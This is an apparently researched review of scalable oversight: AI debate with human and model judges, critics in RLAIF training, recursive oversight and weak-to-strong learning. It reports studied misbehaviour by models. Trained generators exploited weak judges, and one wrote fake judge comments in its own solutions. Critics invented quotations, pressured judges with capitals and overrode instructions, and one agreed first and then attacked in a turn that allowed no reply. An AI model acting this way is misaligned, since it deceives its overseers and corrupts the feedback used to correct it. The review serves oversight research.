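The best-known early experiments gave debaters information that the judge lacked. In Michael, Mahdi and colleagues' *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people debated the answers to questions about a story that the judges could not read. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Many of their mistakes in debates happened because they ended the debate too early, sometimes immediately after changing their minds. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round, which takes more of their time. The debaters were skilled but still missed useful evidence in the stories, so stronger debaters might have helped the judges more.

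Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo for the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two copies of the model read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers over several rounds. The model wrote 16 versions of each statement, and the researchers used the best one. Debates between strong models helped weaker judges find the right answer, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy further. Human judges did better than model judges in every version of the experiment.

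Hiding the text is a convenient way to make a judge less knowledgeable than the debaters, but it doesn't make the judge less skilled. A judge who reads the right sentence of a story can usually understand it, but one without medical training may read the right paragraph of a clinical guideline and still not know whether it applies to the patient. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used model judges and found that debate had no consistent advantage over having the judge answer directly when the debaters had no extra information.

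Human judges also bring mistaken beliefs to a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited judges who held different views on the claims being debated. Debate improved accuracy by 10% overall compared with consultancy. The improvement was 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7% for sceptics who had started out wrong and so most needed correcting.

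### Starting from a mistaken belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 507 people and no hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (life built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the participants in each condition started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

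Each participant chose between two statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the main debate condition, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. In consultancy, one copy argued for one of the statements, and the participant could ask it questions. The researchers also worked out what groups of judges would have decided by voting after a debate.

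| What the judges did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned one AI (consultancy) | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, then decided by majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, then decided by a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from reading a debate and from both kinds of voting were statistically significant, but the gain on related questions could have been due to chance. Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate.

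These judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but they started below the 50% expected from guessing, so they could have made more than half of this gain by ignoring their beliefs and tossing a coin. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, 38 of whom were right before the debate and 53 after it. With groups of this size, the final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy could easily be due to chance.

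The voting results are also weaker than they look. The percentages are consistent with 72 groups, which would mean that weighting by confidence changed the total number of correct verdicts by only two. Carro and colleagues formed the groups from people in the main debate condition and a second condition where judges discussed the debate. Individually, those people were right about 61% of the time after reading a debate, so voting added roughly four percentage points but used several people for each verdict. Discussion did not improve accuracy, with 63.0% of judges right before it and 62.2% after.

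Confidence was more useful for choosing which verdicts to keep. Of the judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate, 75% were right, but only 27.6% of judges were that confident. A developer could accept their verdicts and send the rest to specialists, but the specialists would still do most of the work, and a quarter of the accepted labels would be wrong.

Even 57.6% is a weak training signal. If the errors were random, about 43 such labels would provide as much information as one error-free label, using the (1 − 2e)² rule. The researchers sought out people with mistaken beliefs, so ordinary judges might do better. But the questions were about facts and didn't require long chains of reasoning, and no domain experts had checked the statements.

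### Why model judges gained less

Using weaker models to judge the debates might avoid the shortage of human judges, but only one of the eight models Carro and colleagues tried improved significantly in their first test, which gave the models no mistaken beliefs. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the same as guessing.

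The leading models probably knew most of the facts already, so they had little to learn from the debate. Instructing models to hold true or false beliefs left them more room to improve, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained seven to ten points. But when Claude Sonnet 4 started with a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after.

Adding more model judges didn't reliably improve accuracy, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when they had been right than when they had been wrong. Discussion did help panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. This is consistent with the case for diverse juries, although it's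 unclear whether the mix of models or the mix of personas caused the improvement.

### Knowledge, time or neither

Debate can replace some of a judge's expert knowledge when the judge lacks something a debater can show them, such as the drug label's warning in the warfarin example. If the debaters then disagree about whether a lower dose is safe enough for a frail patient, the debate has narrowed the question to one point, but the judge still needs to be a clinician.

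Narrowing the question could save the clinician's time. Carro and colleagues' debates are 600 words or fewer, so reading one takes two or three minutes. But none of these experiments compared how long experts take to judge an answer with and without a debate, so the time saving is so far theoretical. Irving and colleagues suggest saving more time by training a reward model on human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. They expect this to need relatively little data because judging should be easier than debating.

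Debate reduces the expertise and time a judge needs only if the honest debater can find the error and the judge can recognise it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments among the conditions for debate to work. So a developer who adopts debate because competent judges are scarce would still need some of them.

Training also puts more pressure on a judge than these experiments did. It depends on how much more reward a debater gets for telling the truth than for lying, which Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) propose measuring directly in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. If judges are right 57.6% of the time, the dishonest debater still wins 42.4% of debates. In Carro and colleagues' study, a model following a prompt won those debates without ever learning from the verdicts. None of the human judges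 in these studies faced debaters trained against them, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debaters trained this way exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them.

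## Debate as a training reward when the judge is a weaker model

Researchers who test debate as a training method use a model as the judge because people can't supply enough verdicts for training. They choose a judge weaker than the debaters to imitate people overseeing a system more capable than themselves. As in other forms of RLAIF, the trained model may learn to fool the judge. A critic rewarded for exposing errors could make this harder, but the critic could also learn to fool the judge.

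### Does a critic improve a weak judge's verdicts?

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on questions from nine datasets, with copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro arguing before judges of equal or lower ability. When only the debaters could read the relevant text, debate made most judges more accurate, though judges that read the text themselves did better still. When the judge saw everything the debaters saw, as with questions on mathematics and science, GPT-3.5 judged slightly more accurately after a debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change, and the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better without a debate.

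In other experiments, an AI defended the answer it would have chosen itself, as a model in training would. When nobody opposed the AI, the judge found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong, so training on those verdicts could reinforce its mistakes. Adding an opponent made the judge slightly less accurate when the AI was right but much more accurate when it was wrong.

Kenton and colleagues didn't train any debaters, but Arnesen, Rein and Michael did in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Their training raised the judge's accuracy by four points on reading-comprehension questions.

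*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) returned to tasks where the judge sees everything. A model wrote a solution, and a second copy of it, the critic, decided whether to agree. A weaker model from the same family then judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into another. The baseline was consultancy, where the first model defended its solution and nobody responded.

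An update from June 2026, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, lists the judges' macro-F1, on which full agreement with the correct labels scores 1:

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
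| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing shrank from 14 points to 7. In the three pairings where debate helped, it lowered the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. This matters for training because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to repeat it, while rejecting a correct one only withholds reward.

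A single critique worked as well as a full exchange. In the successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether it saw one critique or the whole debate. Kenton and colleagues had also found three rounds no better than one. A developer who only wants labels could therefore skip the rebuttals and save most of the cost of a debate.

The update also added three pairings on mathematics, and debate significantly beat consultancy in two of them. In one of those two, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after a debate and 0.682 after consultancy, but 0.750 from the solution alone. Hearing only the defence had misled the judge, so debate beat consultancy without improving on the solution alone. A developer who already uses a model judge should compare debate with that baseline.

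A commenter on the update objected that macro-F1 could favour debate, because it penalises a judge that nearly always agrees. In plain accuracy, debate's gains over consultancy in the three successful pairings were smaller but still substantial, at 8 to 11 percentage points. The commenter also argued that a critic that is free to agree is closer to an extra grader than to an opponent.

### Checking the critic or copying it

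Elasky and colleagues found that, for debate to help, the critic had to tell correct solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could from the solution alone, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Whether a model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, a common measure of a critic's promise, did not predict where debate would help, because this was true of every model they tested.

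Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings. The critics were no better than the judges, or better by less than a point, and the judges checked less often when there was a critic. In a review of correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. In the successful pairings, the figure was 78% to 100% in every format. Because neither condition failed without the other, these five pairings can't show whether debate needs both.

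The June update casts doubt on how much even the successful judges were checking the critic's claims. The larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Questions that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too, but Elasky and colleagues think the judge was mostly endorsing the critic's view.

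If so, a developer could get nearly the same labels by asking the critic directly. The stronger model would in effect be grading its own work, with little independent control by the weaker one. That may be acceptable when the critic has no incentive to mislead, but in training it earns reward by winning the debate.

### Training against a judge alone

A judge without a critic can be easy to fool. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics, using the verdicts of various model judges as the reward. The judges saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer. In one case, a model correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added these up to 31 instead of 41, and one of the strongest judges accepted the solution.

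After 150 training steps against a judge with 3 billion parameters, the smaller model's acceptance rate on new problems had risen from 57% to 91%, while its accuracy had fallen from 33% to 25%. With the weakest judge, accuracy fell to 2%. No judge raised either model's average accuracy by more than four percentage points. When Wang used correct answers as the reward, the larger model gained five points, so the judges were at least part of the reason for its weaker results with them. The smaller model made no clear gain even with correct answers.

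*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* argues that exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model being trained. Wang found that exploitation was more clearly linked to how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones at the start, whatever the model's ability. Twelve pairings of model and judge are too few to rule out either explanation, and almost all of Wang's judges were at least as large as the model they judged.

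Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which of a judge's errors a model would exploit. A model can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces the trick by chance and the judge accepts it. Before training began, the researchers therefore multiplied the rate at which the model produced each trick by the rate at which the judge accepted it. The trick with the highest product was the first to take hold in all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, while the trick with the highest acceptance rate was first in six. The researchers had used fine-tuning to make the tricks more common, so the results don't show how often exploitation happens naturally.

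Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. When a problem is hard, as many expert tasks are, a trick that the judge accepts may be the only rewarded answer among several attempts, so training reinforces it strongly.

### Google DeepMind's training experiment

In August 2026 a Google DeepMind team reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that a trained critic had made this kind of exploitation much less of a problem. The team used competition mathematics, where it could check every final answer, and trained one model to play two roles:

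1. As the generator, the model reasons privately and writes a solution.
2. As the critic, the same model reads the solution and argues against it in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Going over the limit costs reward.
3. A weaker judge, which never changes during training, reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The generator's reward is the share of the eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. With six favourable verdicts, the generator gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
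5. Training updates the model in both roles.

The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The model in training, a version of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, started slightly below that score and soon passed it. For comparison, the team also trained the model with rewards from the judge alone, and with rewards based on correct answers.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
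|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Before rounding, debate recovered this share of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with correct answers:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 0.45$$

Burns and colleagues' version of PGR measures the gap from the supervisor's own score instead. If that score is the judge's 66.7%, debate's PGR is 0.76 and the judge alone reaches 0.56. Either way, debate raised peak accuracy by only about two percentage points. The ceiling is also uncertain because it comes from a single training run. If it were 75.9%, the lower end of the team's estimate, debate would have recovered 66% of the gap instead of 45%.

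The team considers the gain in stability more important. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. Reaching 72.6% therefore required stopping training at the right moment, and the researchers needed correct answers to find it. A developer without those answers would see only the rising reward and would probably train for too long. With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak, so stopping late would reduce it only slightly.

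When trained without a critic, the model learned to write comments as if it were the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. Debate largely prevented this, although the model still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

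Simpler changes did not help. When the judge had to choose the better of two solutions, as raters do in RLHF, the generator learned to exploit the judge faster. Making the generator write numbered steps also made the exploitation worse.

Rebuttals were useful when the judge was very weak. The team removed the judge's private reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations and errors, and the judge often believed them. Letting the generator reply raised accuracy almost to the level the normal judge had reached with a single critique. Elasky and colleagues' critics were not trained to win, which may be why replies to them added so little.

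### When the critic fools the judge

These results depended on the word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe the longer argument. A post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that the generator's accuracy then collapsed.

The generator learns from the difference in reward between correct and wrong solutions. Suppose the judge accepts correct solutions in six of eight verdicts and wrong ones in two. Correct solutions then receive a reward of 0.75 and wrong ones 0.25. If the critic persuades the judge to reject everything, both receive 0 and the generator has nothing to learn from.

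Even with the limit, critics used bold type and capital letters and announced catastrophic flaws. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode the instruction. The team partly accepts this behaviour, because a developer keeps only the generator's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. But a limit that stops the critic from pressuring the judge may also stop it from explaining a subtle error.

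The paper contrasts its results with similar experiments by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026). There, the generator's accuracy also rose, and with a weak judge it rose more than it did without a critic. But the judge became less reliable because the critic learned to attack every solution. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

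| | Google DeepMind | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Problems | Hard enough to leave room for improvement | Mostly within the model's ability, so the researchers restricted its reasoning |
| Length of a critique | At most 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens, or very roughly 550 words |
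| Last word | Critic, in the main experiment | Critic |
| Generator's accuracy | Rose, then held steady | Rose |
| Judge's reliability | Held steady for much longer than without a critic | Fell |

The critic had the last word in both main set-ups, so that alone can't explain the difference. Critique length probably matters, given the results of DeepMind's unlimited runs. DeepMind's team also points to the easier problems and the restricted reasoning in the other experiment. Nobody has yet tested these factors separately.

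A generator can improve while its judge gets worse. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, points out that the judge's verdicts only have to be informative on average. A judge that accepts 30% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones rejects most correct solutions, but these still earn six times as much reward on average as wrong ones. The danger is that the critic keeps improving until the judge accepts correct and wrong solutions at the same rate. A developer without correct labels would have trouble telling how close that point was.

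Evidence conflicts on whether the critic needs training. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many solutions, critiques and rebuttals and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. Selecting solutions without a critic lowered accuracy on programming problems, and adding a critic reversed this. Also selecting the most effective critiques made almost no difference. But DeepMind's team got no benefit from critics that didn't train alongside the generator.

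DeepMind's evidence comes from training, but the experiments were preliminary. Arcadia's main test covered only 28 questions, and its critics couldn't reason privately before writing. It also selected from existing answers, which puts less pressure on the judge than training does. Rebuttals helped Arcadia's generators on programming and puzzles but reduced their accuracy on formal proofs, so the best form of debate probably depends on the task.

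### From mathematics to law and medicine

In mathematics and programming, a weak judge can check a critic's claim that a sum is wrong or that a program fails on a certain input by working through that step. It can't calculate whether the reduced dose in the warfarin example is safe for the patient, or whether a legal argument will persuade a court, and a confident false objection may sound as plausible as a true one. DeepMind's team expects sound reasoning to be harder to distinguish from persuasive argument in fields like medicine and law.

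Another problem is that the critic may share the generator's gaps in knowledge. DeepMind used the same model for both, so the critic could catch a slip in a calculation but not supply a fact the model had never learned. Elasky and colleagues also used critics and judges from the same model families. They hope debate could expose hidden assumptions in research proposals, but they have tested it only on tasks with checkable answers.

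DeepMind's team sees the human role as designing the rules of debate and auditing the results. For tasks without clear answers, it suggests using a stronger model to measure progress. Experts would still have to check that model for errors it shares with the judge.

Before training, a developer could have experts grade a random sample of answers and compare their verdicts with those of the critic and the judge. The most useful cases are those where the critic is wrong, because they show whether the judge checks the critic's verdict or copies it. If the critic errs on 15% of answers, 400 expert verdicts would include about 60 such cases, enough to estimate the judge's accuracy on them to within about 13 percentage points.

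These answers should be separate from any used to tune the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a model judge that agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the small set used for tuning, but only 51.9% on the full set.

Experts would also have to grade new answers during training, because the model's behaviour changes. How many depends on the size of the difference the developer wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting one as small as DeepMind's, between 72.6% and 74.7%, they would have to grade about 6,800 answers from each of the two models, assuming separate random samples and the usual 5% significance level. At five minutes per answer, that is over 1,100 hours in total. Detecting a fall from 73% to 63% between two stages of training would take only about 340 answers, or 28 hours, per stage. Experts could therefore discover that training had gone badly wrong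 with far less grading than they would need to show that debate gives a slightly higher peak. But if each answer took a full day to judge, 340 answers would still occupy one expert for well over a year.

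## Recursive oversight and learning from weaker supervisors

When judging one answer takes an expert a full day, a developer can try to split the job into parts that each take minutes. A person decides how to divide the job and combine the results, and AI systems do the parts. Recursive oversight repeats this process with increasingly capable systems. Weak-to-strong generalisation leaves the task whole and trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels, including the mistakes, in the hope that the model will surpass the supervisor.

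### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a method called iterated amplification. For the warfarin question, it might work like this:

1. A clinician asks a smaller question that would help, such as whether the antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect. A copy of the model answers it.
2. The clinician asks a few more, perhaps about the patient's kidneys and the alternative drugs, and combines the replies into an answer to the original question.
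3. Training teaches the model to give that combined answer directly, without the smaller questions.
4. The clinician now has a better assistant and can use it to answer harder questions in the same way.

At first the model's replies are random, so the clinician does all the work. Later the clinician mostly divides questions and combines the model's replies. To save more of the clinician's time, a second model learns to imitate these two steps and produces the training data.

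Amplification works only if a person working with several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. The improvement can be small, because the next round builds on it. But a layperson who has never heard of drug interactions won't ask the copies about them, so amplification still requires someone with the expertise to divide the question, even when no expert is needed to answer it.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks. In one, a rule moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the model has to say where an item ends up after up to 63 moves. A question about 20 moves can be split in two: where the item is after 10 moves, and where 10 more moves take it from there. A short program stood in for the human and split the questions into simpler ones. It had to do this only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, whereas ordinary training on correct answers took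 tens of millions of examples. The model learned almost as quickly as it did from correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question.

This greatly reduces the human input needed, but the program could always divide a question. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments provide no evidence about whether people can divide real tasks.

### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to judging. A developer uses human feedback to train an assistant on a task that people can evaluate. The assistant then helps people evaluate a second system on a harder task, the second system helps them evaluate a third, and so on.

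In one example, an AI system learns to write fantasy novels. An evaluator would have to read each novel in full, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is easier for people to judge than a whole novel. For a research paper, an assistant would check that the experiments were done properly and that the text reflects the results.

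The assistants have to assess every aspect that matters. If they miss one, the new system may change that aspect in whatever way earns more reward, just as models trained on rubrics padded their answers when no criterion penalised length. Leike and colleagues suggest having one system propose the aspects and another look for omissions.

They left open whether mistakes accumulate from one system to the next. If each step kept mistakes within limits, a developer could argue by induction that the whole chain is safe, because people can supervise the first system and each well-supervised system makes it possible to supervise the next.

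### Summarising books that the evaluators hadn't read

In 2021, OpenAI tried the idea on a real task by training GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels averaging over 100,000 words (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). A program cut each book into passages, and the model summarised them, then summarised the summaries until only one was left.

| Level | Text to summarise | Number per book | What evaluators checked the summary against |
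|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | Roughly 450 words of the book | About 200 | The passage |
| First combination | 10 to 13 passage summaries | About 20 | Those summaries |
| Higher combinations | Usually up to 8 summaries from the level below | A few | Those summaries |
| Whole book | The last few summaries | 1 | Those summaries |

Evaluators wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, as in ordinary RLHF. They also saw summaries of earlier parts of the book for context. Reading a whole book took over 12 hours and summarising it took another hour, which together was more than 50 times as long as one small task. In the time it took to produce about 100,000 small labels, they could have summarised at most 2,000 books.

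Evaluators saved time by checking only a sample of the parts. Comparing two summaries of a passage took about four minutes, including reading, so checking all 200 passages of one book would have taken about 13 hours, at least as long as reading the book. A model trained only on summarizing each book's opening passages and combining those summaries for the first time did about as well on whole books as one trained on every level. Recursion may therefore save a lot of expert time in training, but much less if an expert has to vouch for every part of a particular answer.

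For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's on a seven-point scale. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5, ratings that some human summaries also received. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones.

The summaries sometimes lost context. When someone in a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* asks for a character's hand for a dance, the model reported a marriage proposal. The summaries could also omit what mattered in the book as a whole. One summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. The summaries often read like lists of events, and Wu and colleagues point out that a growing love or resentment may appear only in details too minor for any chapter summary.

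Whole-book summaries also scored lower than summaries at any single level, and the way people judged them helps explain why. During training, nobody compared the higher-level summaries with the book. If a passage summary turned the dance into a marriage proposal, a chapter summary that repeated the mistake was faithful to its source and deserved full marks. Wu and colleagues think letting evaluators consult the original text might have helped, but this would have complicated the work, and GPT-3 could read only about 1,500 words at a time.

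Labels also got worse at higher levels, because evaluators agreed less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent. The last model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it, and the researchers never found out why.

Summarizing medical records in parts could cause a similar problem. If warfarin appears in one part of a patient's file and an antibiotic that interacts with it appears in another, neither part seems to call for a warning, and both drugs may be left out of the summaries before anyone sees them together. Current models can read a long file in one pass, but the people checking their work still can't read it in a few minutes. The recursive structure does help with checking, because a reader who doubts a sentence in the final summary can trace it back through the levels to the original passage.

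### Critiques of critiques

An AI critique can be wrong, as when CriticGPT reported bugs that did not exist. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) suggest criticising the critique, then criticising that second critique. They suspect that each level is easier to judge than the one below it, as a manager can assess a report without redoing the work.

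The first test of this used no AI. Some of the 32 participants, all university graduates, answered multiple-choice exam questions. Others read two answers to a question, criticised them and chose an answer of their own. The next group did the same with two of those critiques, and so on. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for people answering alone to 83%, 91% and 94% at the first, second and third levels of critique.

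Each level uses more people's work, so part of this gain could come from the extra effort. If seven people had answered separately and voted, which takes roughly as much effort as one third-level critique, they would have been right 86% of the time. Voting therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and the critiques add about eight points, or five of the 64 questions. On an English exam, the critiques added about ten points.

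The researchers then let two versions of the model Qwen2.5, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, write everything except the last critique. They chose exams on which the models did better than the participants:

| Exam and model | Person answering alone | Person judging AI answers | Person judging AI critiques | Person judging AI critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
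| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People did much better with the AI's work than alone, but in three of the four settings, accuracy fell at the last level. The percentages are consistent with 64 questions per exam, so these drops amount to one to three questions and could be chance. But they don't support the idea that each extra level makes judging easier. At the last level, people were on average only about two points more accurate than the AI critiques they were judging.

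Wen, Lou and colleagues removed questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, which probably made the method look better than it is. The questions it always got wrong are where it makes its most consistent mistakes, which a chain of its own critiques is least likely to expose.

In a test without people, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reached the right answer in 55.5% of its critiques when one of the two answers it was given was right, but in only 1.1% when both were wrong. It could sometimes pick out a right answer, but it almost never came up with one itself. Most of the models tested gained little from criticising their own critiques, though these models are now old and newer ones may do better.

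### How errors compound

Suppose a developer splits a task into five parts, splits each part into five, and does so once more. That makes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 small parts. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is

$$1 - 0.99^{125} \approx 0.715$$

or about 71%. One wrong part may not matter in a book summary, but it can invalidate a proof or hide a dangerous interaction. To bring the chance of any mistake down to 1%, each part could be wrong only about once in 12,500 times.

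If the mistakes were independent, doing each part three times and taking the majority answer would reduce the 71% to under 4%. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If all the copies were wrong together on 0.2% of parts, the chance of at least one mistake would be 22% or more, however many copies voted.

Error correction also has to keep working as the levels add up. Let e be the error rate at one level, a the rate of new mistakes made when combining five parts, and c the chance that a mistake in one part spoils the combined answer. As long as mistakes are rare, the error rate at the next level is approximately

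$$e_{\text{next}} = a + 5ce$$

With five parts, c has to be below 20%, or each level passes on more errors than it receives. Suppose e and a both start at 1%. If 10% of mistakes get through, the error rate is 1.9% after three levels and never exceeds 2%. If 30% get through, it is about 8% after three levels and keeps climbing.

The person or model combining the parts must therefore catch most of the mistakes, or combine the parts in a way that makes most mistakes harmless. Some of Christiano and colleagues' artificial tasks allowed this. When the program looked for the shortest route through a network, it checked that the suggested next stop was connected to the current one, and it returned a question mark if the replies didn't fit together. A clinician could similarly look up a cited drug label or ask for the same dose calculation in two different ways. Such checks are harder to devise for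 judgments like whether a lower dose is safe enough for a frail patient.

### How many steps a chain should have

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, try to predict how often a whole chain of oversight would succeed. They treat each step as a game between an overseer and a more capable system that tries to defeat it. Both get Elo ratings, which chess uses to compare players. If the overseer's rating in the game is E_G and the other system's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

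$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give 50%, and a 400-point disadvantage leaves the overseer with 9%.

A model's skill at a particular game can differ from its general ability, which the researchers measure by its Chatbot Arena rating. They assume that skill stays flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off once the model plays as well as the game allows. As general ability increases, skill can rise faster for either the overseer or the system it oversees. Oversight gets easier with progress if the overseer's skill rises faster.

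In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps narrows the gap between overseer and overseen at each one, but also adds more chances to fail. Engels and colleagues calculate the product for every number of steps from 1 to 20 and choose the number with the highest chance of success.

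Suppose an overseer would beat a system of equal general ability 91% of the time, and both sides' skill rises point for point with general ability. The formulas then give:

| Gap in general ability | Success in one step | Best number of steps | Success with that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 points | 50% | 2 | 58% |
| 800 points | 9% | 4 | 33% |
| 1,200 points | 1% | 6 | 19% |

In the best chains, each step covers 200 points and succeeds 76% of the time. Using several steps works much better than a single step, but success still declines as the gap widens, because a wider gap needs more steps and each step can fail. Using too many steps also lowers success, which drops to 23% across the 800-point gap with ten steps. If the overseer would usually lose even to a system of equal ability, one step is best.

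Of the four games that the researchers tested with language models, debate had the highest estimated rate of successful oversight. The overseer acted as judge, and its opponents were debaters who could read material that it couldn't. More capable models were better judges but not more successful debaters, which is encouraging. But the estimated success rate across a 400-point gap was only 51.7%, and a judge choosing at random in a single step would be right half the time. The estimates for the other games, which involved detecting deception or hidden faults, were far lower, although guessing would almost never win those games. In general, success fell further as the overseen system became stronger.

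These figures are projections. The models in the study spanned only 274 points of general ability, so no two were 400 points apart. The debates used 20 questions from each of four datasets, and on one dataset capable models judged hardly any better than weak ones. The researchers also played only single steps and multiplied the results, which assumes that failures at different steps are independent. That assumption would fail if one overseer passed a blind spot to the next, or if a later step repaired an earlier mistake.

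### Training a strong model on weak labels

Unlike recursive oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation does not require a task that people can divide into parts. Burns and colleagues found in 2023 that strong models trained on weak models' labels could outperform the weak models.

This is possible because pretraining may already have given the model much of the knowledge it needs, so the labels mainly specify the task. Suppose a supervisor labels medical answers as safe or unsafe and mislabels a random 10% of them. A model pretrained on a lot of pharmacology may learn to predict whether an answer is actually safe, since that matches most of the labels, instead of memorising the scattered errors. But if the supervisor is always wrong about one antibiotic, those errors are consistent, and the model can learn them too.

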